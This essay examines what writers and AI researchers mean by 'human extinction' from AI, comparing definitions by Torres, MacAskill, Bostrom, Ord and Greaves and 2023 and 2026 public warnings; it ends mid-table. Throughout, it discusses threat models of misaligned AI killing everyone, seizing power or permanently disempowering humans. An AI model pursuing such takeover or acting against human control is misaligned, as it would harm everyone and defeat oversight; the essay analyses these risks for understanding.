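# What people mean when they warn that AI could cause human extinction

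## What can "human extinction" mean?

Human extinction is the end of the human species. Some researchers, philosophers and heads of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could cause it. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, is 22 words long and does not define extinction.

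Two people can each put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and mean different things. One means a 10% chance that every human dies. The other means a 2% chance that everyone dies and an 8% chance that people live on but AI systems run the world and humans never regain control. The first person therefore considers everyone's death five times as likely as the second does. A survey can hide this difference if its question combines the two outcomes. For example, the AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

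The meaning of "human extinction" also depends on who counts as human. Some writers use "humanity" for *Homo sapiens* alone, while others include whatever beings come after us.

### Some basic vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of many of those who warn about AI, imagines that such a system would process information millions of times faster than a brain does, so that a person reaching over to unplug it would seem to take centuries.

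An AI is misaligned when its aims go against what its makers intended, even if it hates no one. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) retells the usual illustration, in which someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes, which does not by itself imply that people die. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, and it can happen whether or not humans survive.

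Two further terms describe what humans might become. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or is made by them, and has capacities far beyond any present human's. A genetically altered person with an indefinite lifespan would be an example. An upload is a person's mind run as software after a scan of their brain. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a successful upload would keep the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

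### Terminal, final and normative extinction

In biology, a species is extinct when all its individuals have died, according to the *extinction* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity. The *Human extinction* page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), defines human extinction the same way, as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*.

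Torres thinks one test for extinction is not enough. Their book *Human Extinction* distinguishes at least six types of extinction, and Torres picks out three as relevant to AI.

*Terminal extinction* occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, as the dodo did. It makes no difference what, if anything, comes next.

*Final extinction* is one type of terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever without leaving successors.

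*Normative extinction* occurs when humanity does leave successors, but they lack something that they ought to have.

Normative extinction is the hardest of these to apply because it depends on what our successors "ought" to have. A common requirement is consciousness. Torres asks the reader to picture a world exactly like ours, with people who write poetry and cheer for their teams, except that none of them has any experiences. Many of the people Torres criticises would find no value in that world, and would think leaving the Earth to unconscious machines no better than leaving it to nobody. Others would also want our successors to have a moral status like ours, meaning roughly that their interests matter as much as ours do. Two people with different requirements can look at the same machines and disagree about whether normative extinction has taken place.

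Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, uses a broader definition of normative extinction than Torres's 2023 article. Mantella defines it as the end of whichever properties we value in humanity, and drops the condition about successors. Normative extinction could then happen while *Homo sapiens* lives on. Mantella's example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, where human bodies survive but what we would recognise as humanity does not. This broader definition changes some of the answers in the table below.

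Torres's labels have also changed between texts. In an earlier comment on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Torres defined "terminal extinction" in a way that required humans to leave no successors. Torres now calls this "final extinction". At the time, they used a separate term, "phyletic extinction", for the case in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species.

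### Human extinction and total extinction

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, defined human extinction differently in 2025. He uses *human extinction* to mean that the population of *Homo sapiens* and of the wider human lineage, including descendant species, posthumans and uploads, falls to zero. He uses *total extinction* to mean the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI.

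Human extinction can happen without total extinction in at least two ways. AI could take over and build its own civilisation, or another animal could evolve higher intelligence after humans had gone. MacAskill imagines a civilisation of gorillas, for example.

This distinction arose in an online debate on whether it matters more to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers meant total extinction. MacAskill pointed out that if an AI kills every human and carries on, intelligent life from Earth has survived, so most work on AI safety does nothing to prevent "extinction" in the debate's sense. A person who thought it most important to stop a superintelligence from killing *Homo sapiens* would have had to vote for better futures rather than preventing extinction. MacAskill expected few voters to understand this.

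The 2025 definition also differs from one MacAskill used earlier. In a 2021 paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, "human" covered *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres observes that an AI that exterminated our species could be human in that sense if it was our descendant and had that moral status. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, which allows the same result with fewer conditions. In 2025, by contrast, MacAskill gave a world run by AI after a takeover as an example of human extinction.

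### Five cases

The table applies the five terms to five possible futures. The uploading scenario is one in which everyone's biological body eventually dies and nobody has biological children afterwards.

| Case | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Normative extinction | Human extinction (MacAskill) | Total extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and builds its own civilisation | Yes | Unclear; no if the AI is a successor | Yes, if the AI is a successor and lacks what matters | Yes | No |
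| Humans survive without power | No | No | No in Torres's wording; possible in Mantella's | No | No |
| Everyone chooses to upload | Yes | No | Only if uploads lack what matters | No | No |
| Enhanced descendants outlive the last *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | Only if the descendants lack what matters | No | No |
| A pandemic leaves no one and no successor | Yes | Yes | No in Torres's wording; yes in Mantella's | Yes | Yes, unless another species later evolves high intelligence |

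The definitions come closest to agreeing on the pandemic. The one surprising entry is the "no" under normative extinction, which follows from Torres's wording because the pandemic leaves no successors to fall short of any standard. This does not make the pandemic a milder outcome, since someone who cares about consciousness would regret an empty world as much as a world of unconscious machines.

Survival without power does not count as extinction under any of the terms, except on Mantella's reading. So the person in the opening example who gave eight of their ten points to disempowerment was using the wrong word for most of what they feared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates these outcomes. It defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over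 the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be alive and even prosperous. The paper also lists a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover. Any of these dangers is usually called an existential risk, which means a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could have had.

Still, some futures with survivors may count as human extinction. Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. The species is not extinct, but humanity may be over. In another example, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. Finneron-Burns concludes that "humanity" should mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By that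 standard, the survivors of both disasters are no longer humanity. People who lost power to AI but kept their culture and lived well presumably still would be. Whether disempowered people count as humanity therefore depends on how bad their disempowerment is, and we can't tell that from the word "disempowerment" alone.

Torres's and MacAskill's definitions differ most over uploads and enhanced descendants. If either replaced us entirely, Torres would call it terminal extinction, because no member of *Homo sapiens* would remain. MacAskill would not call it human extinction, because his definition counts uploads and descendant species as part of the human lineage. Philosophers dispute whether such a change should be called extinction, and Finneron-Burns, for one, holds that humanity would have ended if uploads replaced us. In practice, people can agree in words while wanting incompatible outcomes.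 Torres imagines two people who both say we should avoid human extinction. One wants *Homo sapiens* to continue. The other counts our descendants as human too, and may be working to create a posthuman species to take our place, which the first would find repugnant.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) focuses on human survival partly because people can agree on it more easily than on what makes an AI "beneficial". But it concedes that survival is also debatable, since it may become unclear what a human being is.

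The remaining case is the misaligned AI, which most people probably picture when they hear the warnings. It kills everyone, but it is unclear whether this is final extinction. In 2023 Torres concluded that it is not, because a successor is "anything that succeeds or comes after us" and the AI still exists after humanity is gone. Torres calls this a technological case of parricide, because humanity is killed by the successor whose existence prevents the extinction from being final. Since this successor only makes paperclips, the event is a terminal and a normative extinction. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* in 2025, Torres again named superintelligent AIs among the possible successors.

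A few months later, Torres used narrower wording. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, final extinction means our species dying out without leaving any "posthuman descendants". A misaligned AI that makes paperclips could be called a descendant, because it comes after us and humans made it. But a burglar who kills a homeowner and moves in also comes after the owner, and nobody would call the burglar an heir. If a descendant must inherit some human values or human minds, the AI does not qualify and the extinction is final. Torres's texts do not settle which sense of "descendant" should apply.

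Normative extinction depends on the same unsettled point and also on a judgement about the AI. The paperclip maker is an easy example because its civilisation is obviously pointless. But an AI could have aims that its makers never intended and still be conscious, or build something that some people would admire. Observers would then disagree about whether a normative extinction had occurred, even if they agreed on every fact about the human deaths.

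Terminal extinction fits this case best. It requires only that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left or ever will be, whatever the AI is like. MacAskill's definition of human extinction also covers this case, but only if the AI counts as outside the human lineage. His examples show that he places it outside. A reader of Torres's piece in Truthdig could think otherwise, because MacAskill's definition includes the word "posthumans" and Torres notes that people often use that word for superintelligent AIs.

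The drawback of "terminal extinction" is that it describes only the end state, so it also covers a future in which everyone chose to upload. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes this state, Being Extinct, from the process, Going Extinct. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that it would be better if humanity died out but rejects killing as a means, divides the process into "killing-extinction", which is involuntary, and "dying-extinction", which is not. A misaligned AI that wiped out humanity would cause a terminal extinction by killing. If everyone freely uploaded and the last biological bodies died naturally, that would also be a terminal extinction, but without killing.

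## How did the founding texts on existential risk define the loss?

The idea of existential risk comes mainly from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Both define the loss as everything that intelligent life from Earth, or humanity in a broad sense, could have gone on to do, rather than as the end of *Homo sapiens*. Critics such as Torres infer that people who think this way would accept the end of our species if something good enough replaced it.

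### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom counts some outcomes that people survive as terminal, such as a life sentence in prison for one person or permanent enslavement for a people.

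By his definition, a risk is existential if the bad outcome would wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The disasters fall into four classes:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
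- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually evolves until the things we value have all but disappeared.

Of Bostrom's four categories, only bangs have to begin with mass death. The other three are ways of missing or losing a good posthuman future. By "posthumanity" Bostrom means a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". A world where everyone lives to old age in peace could therefore be an existential disaster if technology stopped advancing for good. Bostrom accepts this and lists "technological arrest" as one of his crunches, in which the step to a posthuman world proves too difficult and never happens.

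In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes of disaster, so it is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but he also gave shrieks a substantial probability.

AI appears in two of the classes. Bostrom's bangs include a badly programmed superintelligence that might turn the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing everyone in the process. His shrieks include one that might take over and pursue its faulty goals. But in the first case intelligent life from Earth survives, as MacAskill noted in the debate on total extinction. A commenter had already raised this objection in 2011 under a forum post about Bostrom's work, *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*.

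On a literal reading, then, an AI that kills everyone and carries on has not caused a bang. It has still caused an existential disaster under the second half of the definition if what it builds is worth little. If it built something wonderful, neither half would clearly apply. In a footnote about a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, Bostrom allows that it might count as "some form of posthumanity".

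### Who counts as "humanity"?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom kept both halves of the definition but specified that the extinction must be premature, meaning that it comes before technological maturity. Technological maturity is the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. If humanity realises a good part of its potential before dying out, say in the heat death of the universe, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

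He also replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization (humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of the value it could have created) and subsequent ruination (humanity starts well but later loses everything).

In this 2013 paper, Bostrom defines humanity broadly, as intelligent life originating on Earth. A note explains that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He uses the broad definition because the boundaries of a biological species may not match what we have reason to value. He argues that if people altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently preventing all such change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

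Bostrom does not welcome every successor to humanity. He classes a world left to unconscious machines as a flawed realization, however rich and capable the machines become. Such a world would also be a normative extinction in Torres's sense.

The definition leaves unclear how to treat a new intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after humans had gone. Bostrom discusses this case and treats humanity as extinct, though the new species would also be intelligent life originating on Earth. In *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, MichaelA (2020) quotes an earlier remark by Bostrom that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. MichaelA therefore prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants".

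In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential. The other two are a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a permanent dystopia, which Ord describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

Ord's "humanity" also covers more than our species. In a passage that MichaelA reproduces, Ord says he does not think only humans count. Humans are central to his definition because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we ever give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them.

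The same machine could pass Bostrom's test and fail Ord's. An AI that wanted only paperclips could be very good at science and technology, so it might well pass Bostrom's test for intelligence. It would fail Ord's if no moral argument could influence it.

### The end of the species without a catastrophe

Under either definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential catastrophe, as long as valuable successors followed. Greaves (2023) develops this point most fully in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She argues that an AI replacing us as the dominant species "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the AI had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even if the AI were not sentient and humanity died out, there might still be no existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other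 beings with good lives.

Greaves also turns the idea into a formula. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) its expected value if some event C happens, and V(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do, and that 50% would also be reasonable. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future, so the formula asks whether the event destroys most of it.

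The formula has no separate term for the number of people killed. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what is at stake is 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which assumes a billion people at a time on Earth for another billion years. The roughly eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number. If every life counts equally, an event that killed all of them but left the rest of the future's value intact would fall far below either threshold. Greaves remarks that the direct harm from such events is large by any normal standard, but this harm is not what the concept mainly measures.

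### From the definition to the motive

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk only establish which events the term covers. The definitions do not imply that they would accept everyone being killed as long as the successors were good enough. Similarly, the legal definition of genocide does not cover the murder of a single stranger, but nobody concludes that its drafters had no objection to murder.

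Bostrom's classification allows for this distinction. In 2013 he graded the scope of a risk from personal through local and global up to "pan-generational", meaning that it affects nearly all future generations. The worst severity is "crushing", which includes death. Killing everyone alive would be a global and crushing harm even if wonderful successors followed, but in that case it would not be "existential". Bostrom also warns against treating that label as a moral verdict. He writes that it is "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad", since one might, for instance, prevent a worse one.

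Bostrom also argues that killing everyone is wrong in itself. If a small genocide is wrong and a large one no less wrong, he writes, "we might conjecture that committing omnicide is also wrong", omnicide being the killing of everyone. The wording is strangely timid, but it comes in a section where he is collecting support from moral views other than the simplified utilitarianism he has used up to that point. He adds that we have more reason to prevent a natural disaster the more people it would kill, an argument that does not depend on future generations.

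Critics have better evidence when they say that these texts give the most weight to the future. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that the worst disasters in history, including the world wars and the Black Death, were tragic for the people affected but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. His 2002 diagram of risks described existential ones as "global", but by 2008 it described them as "transgenerational". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) reproduces the figure that shows this change. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives, by multiplying 10<sup>16</sup> lives by one in a hundred million.

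Present lives count in this arithmetic, but future lives far outweigh them. Someone who followed only the arithmetic would have to approve of a massacre that made the future very slightly safer. Bostrom offers the priority on avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb and says that there are other moral ends, but this leaves open how he would weigh those ends if killing people really did lead to a better future. The nearest case in the 2002 paper concerns a country that refuses to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. Bostrom would permit a pre-emptive attack on such a country as a last resort, with no more force than necessary and perhaps compensation afterwards. The purpose of that attack, though, is to stop everyone from being killed, not to make way for successors.

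In another passage from 2002, which runs counter to the critics' charge, Bostrom observed that many of us very much want not to die, and that one might think a good posthuman world should include as many as possible of the people then alive. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would be an existential disaster if it came eighty years later, because nearly all of those people would have died before it. The 150,000 deaths a day at that time would already be part of the disaster. Bostrom left open whether to accept this view. If one does, the survival of living people becomes part of the potential that we must not lose.

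The evidence that Ord cares about present lives comes mostly from his biography. He first worked on global health and poverty, and says he was slow to turn to the future because there was so much needless suffering in the present. He pledged to give at least a tenth of his lifetime earnings to people in poverty and founded Giving What We Can, whose members have pledged more than £1 billion to effective charities. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he later promised to live on £18,000 a year and give away the rest.

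Given his record, it would be odd to call Ord indifferent to whether living people die. That record is weaker evidence about whether he would regret a peaceful succession, in which nobody was killed but no *Homo sapiens* remained. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, a talk for the website Edge, he calls humanity a seed that could "grow into something even more amazing", and in the same sentence speaks of protecting our present.

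### Bostrom's 2026 paper

More recently, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes an argument that counts only people who already exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

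In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below about 33%.

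Bostrom does not recommend running a 97% risk. In his later models, AI becomes safer over time, so waiting has benefits as well as drawbacks. In many of them, the best course is to reach highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

That complaint differs from Torres's because, in Bostrom's model, the people who run the risk are the same people who would get the longer lives, and no successor benefits from their deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not show that he has given up his earlier concern with future generations, though. He chose to analyse one moral perspective and left the other for later work, and according to a note above the online version, factors outside the paper also matter to the best timing overall. He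 also sets aside digital minds with moral status, among other subjects, so we cannot tell from the paper whether he thinks their lives could make up for the loss of ours.

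## What do the people who warn of extinction say they mean?

People who warn the public about AI rarely define their terms the way Bostrom and Ord do. Most well-known warnings are only a sentence or two long. Some people claim that everyone will die, and some warn of "extinction" without explaining the word. Others warn of extinction or something equally bad, or of humans losing control of AI.

Torres doubts that many of these speakers use "extinction" in its ordinary sense. In Salon (2023), Torres wrote about "TESCREALists", people in any of seven related movements that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group under the acronym TESCREAL. The movements include transhumanism, which wants to enhance people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres argued that when TESCREALists talk about avoiding human extinction, "they don't mean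 what you might think". The article appeared less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It does not include the word "human", and it gives no probability, date or account of how AI might cause extinction. Someone could sign it believing that AI will probably kill everyone, or believing that the chance is one in a thousand and that this is still too high.

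Most readers would probably take "extinction" to mean mass death, because the statement compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, encouraged this reading in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he warned that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". He listed "disempowerment" separately, among the immediate risks of AI, along with malicious use and misinformation. So he did not count every loss of human power as extinction, though by disempowerment he probably meant something milder than AI running the world forever. In a newsletter the following week, staff at the Center again treated extinction as one risk among several and did not define it.

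Hendrycks told The New York Times that the statement was so short because a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message", according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*. This explains why the statement left out remedies, but it does not suggest that the organisers were avoiding an argument about who counts as human.

The short wording still let people sign the statement without settling that argument. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who looks forward to people merging with machines, signed it, and so did Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who has argued against genetically enhancing human beings. If everyone merged with machines, Kurzweil might think humanity was flourishing, while McKibben might think it had ended.

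Bruce Schneier, a security expert who also signed, later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". His signature shows that he took AI seriously as a danger, but not that he thought it might kill everyone, so we can't tell from the list how many signatories feared extinction.

### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

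Yudkowsky had been much more explicit two months earlier in a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Business Insider quoted him as saying that he and many other researchers expected the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like present circumstances, to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

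The rest of the article makes a figurative reading very hard to defend. Yudkowsky writes that the dead would include "children who did not choose this", and he wants policymakers to realise that their own children would be among them. That would be a strange way to describe a gradual change into posthumans. In Benatar's terms, Yudkowsky is warning of a killing-extinction.

His sentence in Time describes the most likely result, not a certain one, and applies only if someone builds such an AI under roughly present conditions. The title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional but omits "most likely".

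Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not mean the book's title to express complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, one of the book's online supplements, they compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. The friend might survive if an ambulance came quickly and a brilliant doctor invented a cure, but the warning would still be right.

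This explanation changes how certain the claim is, but "dies" still has its ordinary meaning. The authors expect that a smarter-than-human AI would use up the Earth's resources in pursuing some goal and wipe out humanity in the process. They write that "our real loved ones" will very probably die unless governments intervene.

Yudkowsky and Soares also extend the comparison to survival, saying that the doctor's miracle cure might leave the friend paralysed from the neck down. They mean that even the unlikely futures in which AI keeps some people alive may not be good ones. They treat a bad life under AI as a separate outcome from "dying", one that is much less likely but would also be a reason not to build the AI.

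By "everyone dies" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mean that AI would kill people and that no later generations would follow. The title leaves out the second part, and Bostrom's reply that everyone dies if nobody builds it relies on that omission. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die eventually, but their children and grandchildren can carry on. Bostrom's reply therefore describes a different event, though it is still relevant to someone who cares only about how long present people live.

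### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His main claim, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), was that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

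Fortune (2026) noted that people more senior than Coxon had given versions of the same warning at least four times since 2023. But Coxon's posts received more than 100 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science (how to make an AI's aims match what its makers intend), then replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that this was his personal estimate, not a company forecast. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

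Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the oversight of AI, also responded, stressing that he was not writing on behalf of the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. He ended by saying he hoped his work would make "these extinction-level bad outcomes" less likely.

The three statements differ, although people discussed them as if they were one warning. Coxon and Marks were describing what AI developers in general believe, and only Hubinger gave a probability of his own. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post but gave a timeframe of a decade, while Coxon's was about four years. The most important difference for the meaning of "extinction" is that Coxon's "us all" and Hubinger's "all humans" mean that no one survives, while Marks's parenthesis allows for a future in which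 people are still alive.

Journalists blurred these differences when they shortened the posts:

- Fortune (2026) carried a report in which Coxon warned that some people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life". Threatening human life is much weaker than killing everyone.
- Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted Marks only as far as "human extinction" and left out the parenthesis. Her readers would think that Marks and Hubinger had described the same outcome.
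- TechSpot attributed to Coxon a claim close to Marks's, that AI could bring about "the end of all human life" in the next few years. This version also omits the "similarly bad outcomes".
- Nairobi Law Monthly turned Hubinger's words into a "species-ending risk". That phrase would also cover everyone choosing to upload, but Hubinger had written about killing.

Some critics thought that the researchers did not believe their own warnings, and that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations or to invite regulation that would favour them. Coxon had denied in his thread that this was a "marketing stunt". He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that Hubinger and Marks were, because they still worked at a company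 preparing to go public.

The age of the belief is evidence that the others are sincere. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in this field were writing that superintelligence could destroy all human life when such AI was still pure science fiction. Promoting a share offering can't have been their motive in 2008, because they had none to promote. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Yet he thinks Coxon acted with good intentions and that a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, genuinely holds similar views. Because Lambert rejects the warning, he has little reason to flatter the people who gave it.

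Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. If so, some of the vaguer public warnings may come from people who fear that everyone will die. But he named no one, so we can't use his remark to interpret any particular statement.

### What would be "similarly bad"?

Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling how people, firms and AI agents interact, found Marks's parenthesis "grimly funny". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes could possibly be as bad as human extinction. He favours regulating AI, but thinks people who talk about losses this large should be precise about them.

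He uses a standard way of breaking down a risk:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the hazard, E is the exposure (the value of what is at risk) and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. If AI causes extinction, the exposure is every human life from that moment until the Sun burns out. If AI dominates people without killing them, they may still have children, but they lose their power and freedom.

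The vulnerability also differs. We would ask epidemiologists whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. To judge whether AI could dominate billions of people, Benthall would look at the history of some humans dominating others, and at whether people could sabotage the AI's supplies of energy and components. Someone who gives one probability for "extinction or similarly bad outcomes" is therefore combining two risks that need different evidence.

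Benthall suggests what the second risk might be. He had heard Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, tell the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Humans keep billions of chickens and decide how they live and when they die, so Hinton's comparison is about domination rather than extinction. Benthall remarks that this is where the "similarly bad outcomes" come in.

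Other possible meanings include Ord's permanent dystopia and the disempowerment that the survey of AI researchers grouped with extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that people who survived a takeover would still be disempowered. Marks could have meant any of these, so Benthall is right that the post is unclear, but he is wrong if he thinks nobody has an answer.

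The word "similarly" is harder to justify. Bostrom and Ord can call permanent disempowerment about as bad as extinction because they compare how much of the future's potential each one destroys. But many people would not call the two outcomes similarly bad, because they would much rather live under the control of AI than see their children killed, even if humanity's long-term prospects were equally poor in both cases. Marks sides with Bostrom and Ord here without mentioning the disagreement.

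Cal Newport, a computer scientist, objects to the word "AI" instead. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Hubinger was probably talking about a much narrower kind of system, in which an ordinary computer program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Newport is worried about the versions that have hacking tools and few safety checks, use a model with its guardrails removed, and run for days without supervision. He thinks companies could stop developing these and lose almost no revenue.

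Newport's description would help a regulator decide what to restrict. Benthall liked it but found it too vague, since it does not specify how long an agent must run or how dangerous its tools must be. It also shifts the subject away from superintelligence, which Hubinger's post was about. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He could be right, but then he is disputing Hubinger's prediction rather than explaining what Hubinger meant.

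His summary of the researchers' position is less careful. He writes that they "likely can't prevent" a disaster, but Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with thinking that disaster probably won't happen. He also writes that they have no interest in stopping, but Coxon had just resigned, and Marks had written that many employees "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed an open letter to that effect.

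### "Doom" and loss of control

Many people in the field give their estimates as p(doom), the probability of doom. Goedecke defines this as how likely you think AI is to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and reports that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. If a speaker gives only a number, we can't tell which definition they are using.

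The same reporters list Hinton's 10% to 20% as a p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the same range as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The article compares it with a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's words cover many outcomes that people would survive, so his 25% and Hinton's 10% to 20% may not estimate the same thing.

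Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, made a more detailed statement when he rejoined the organisation in September 2026. He wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that if this happens, "most people could die". He expects the loss of control under that condition, but presents the deaths only as a possibility. The death of most people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not be extinction if the rest survived.

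Semafor nevertheless reported his statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The headline fits Hinton better, since he calls a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate" in the same report.

The table compares the outcome each person described with the chance and the date they gave.

| Speaker | Outcome | Chance | When |
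|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Everyone on Earth dies | The most likely result if someone builds superhuman AI in present conditions | No date |
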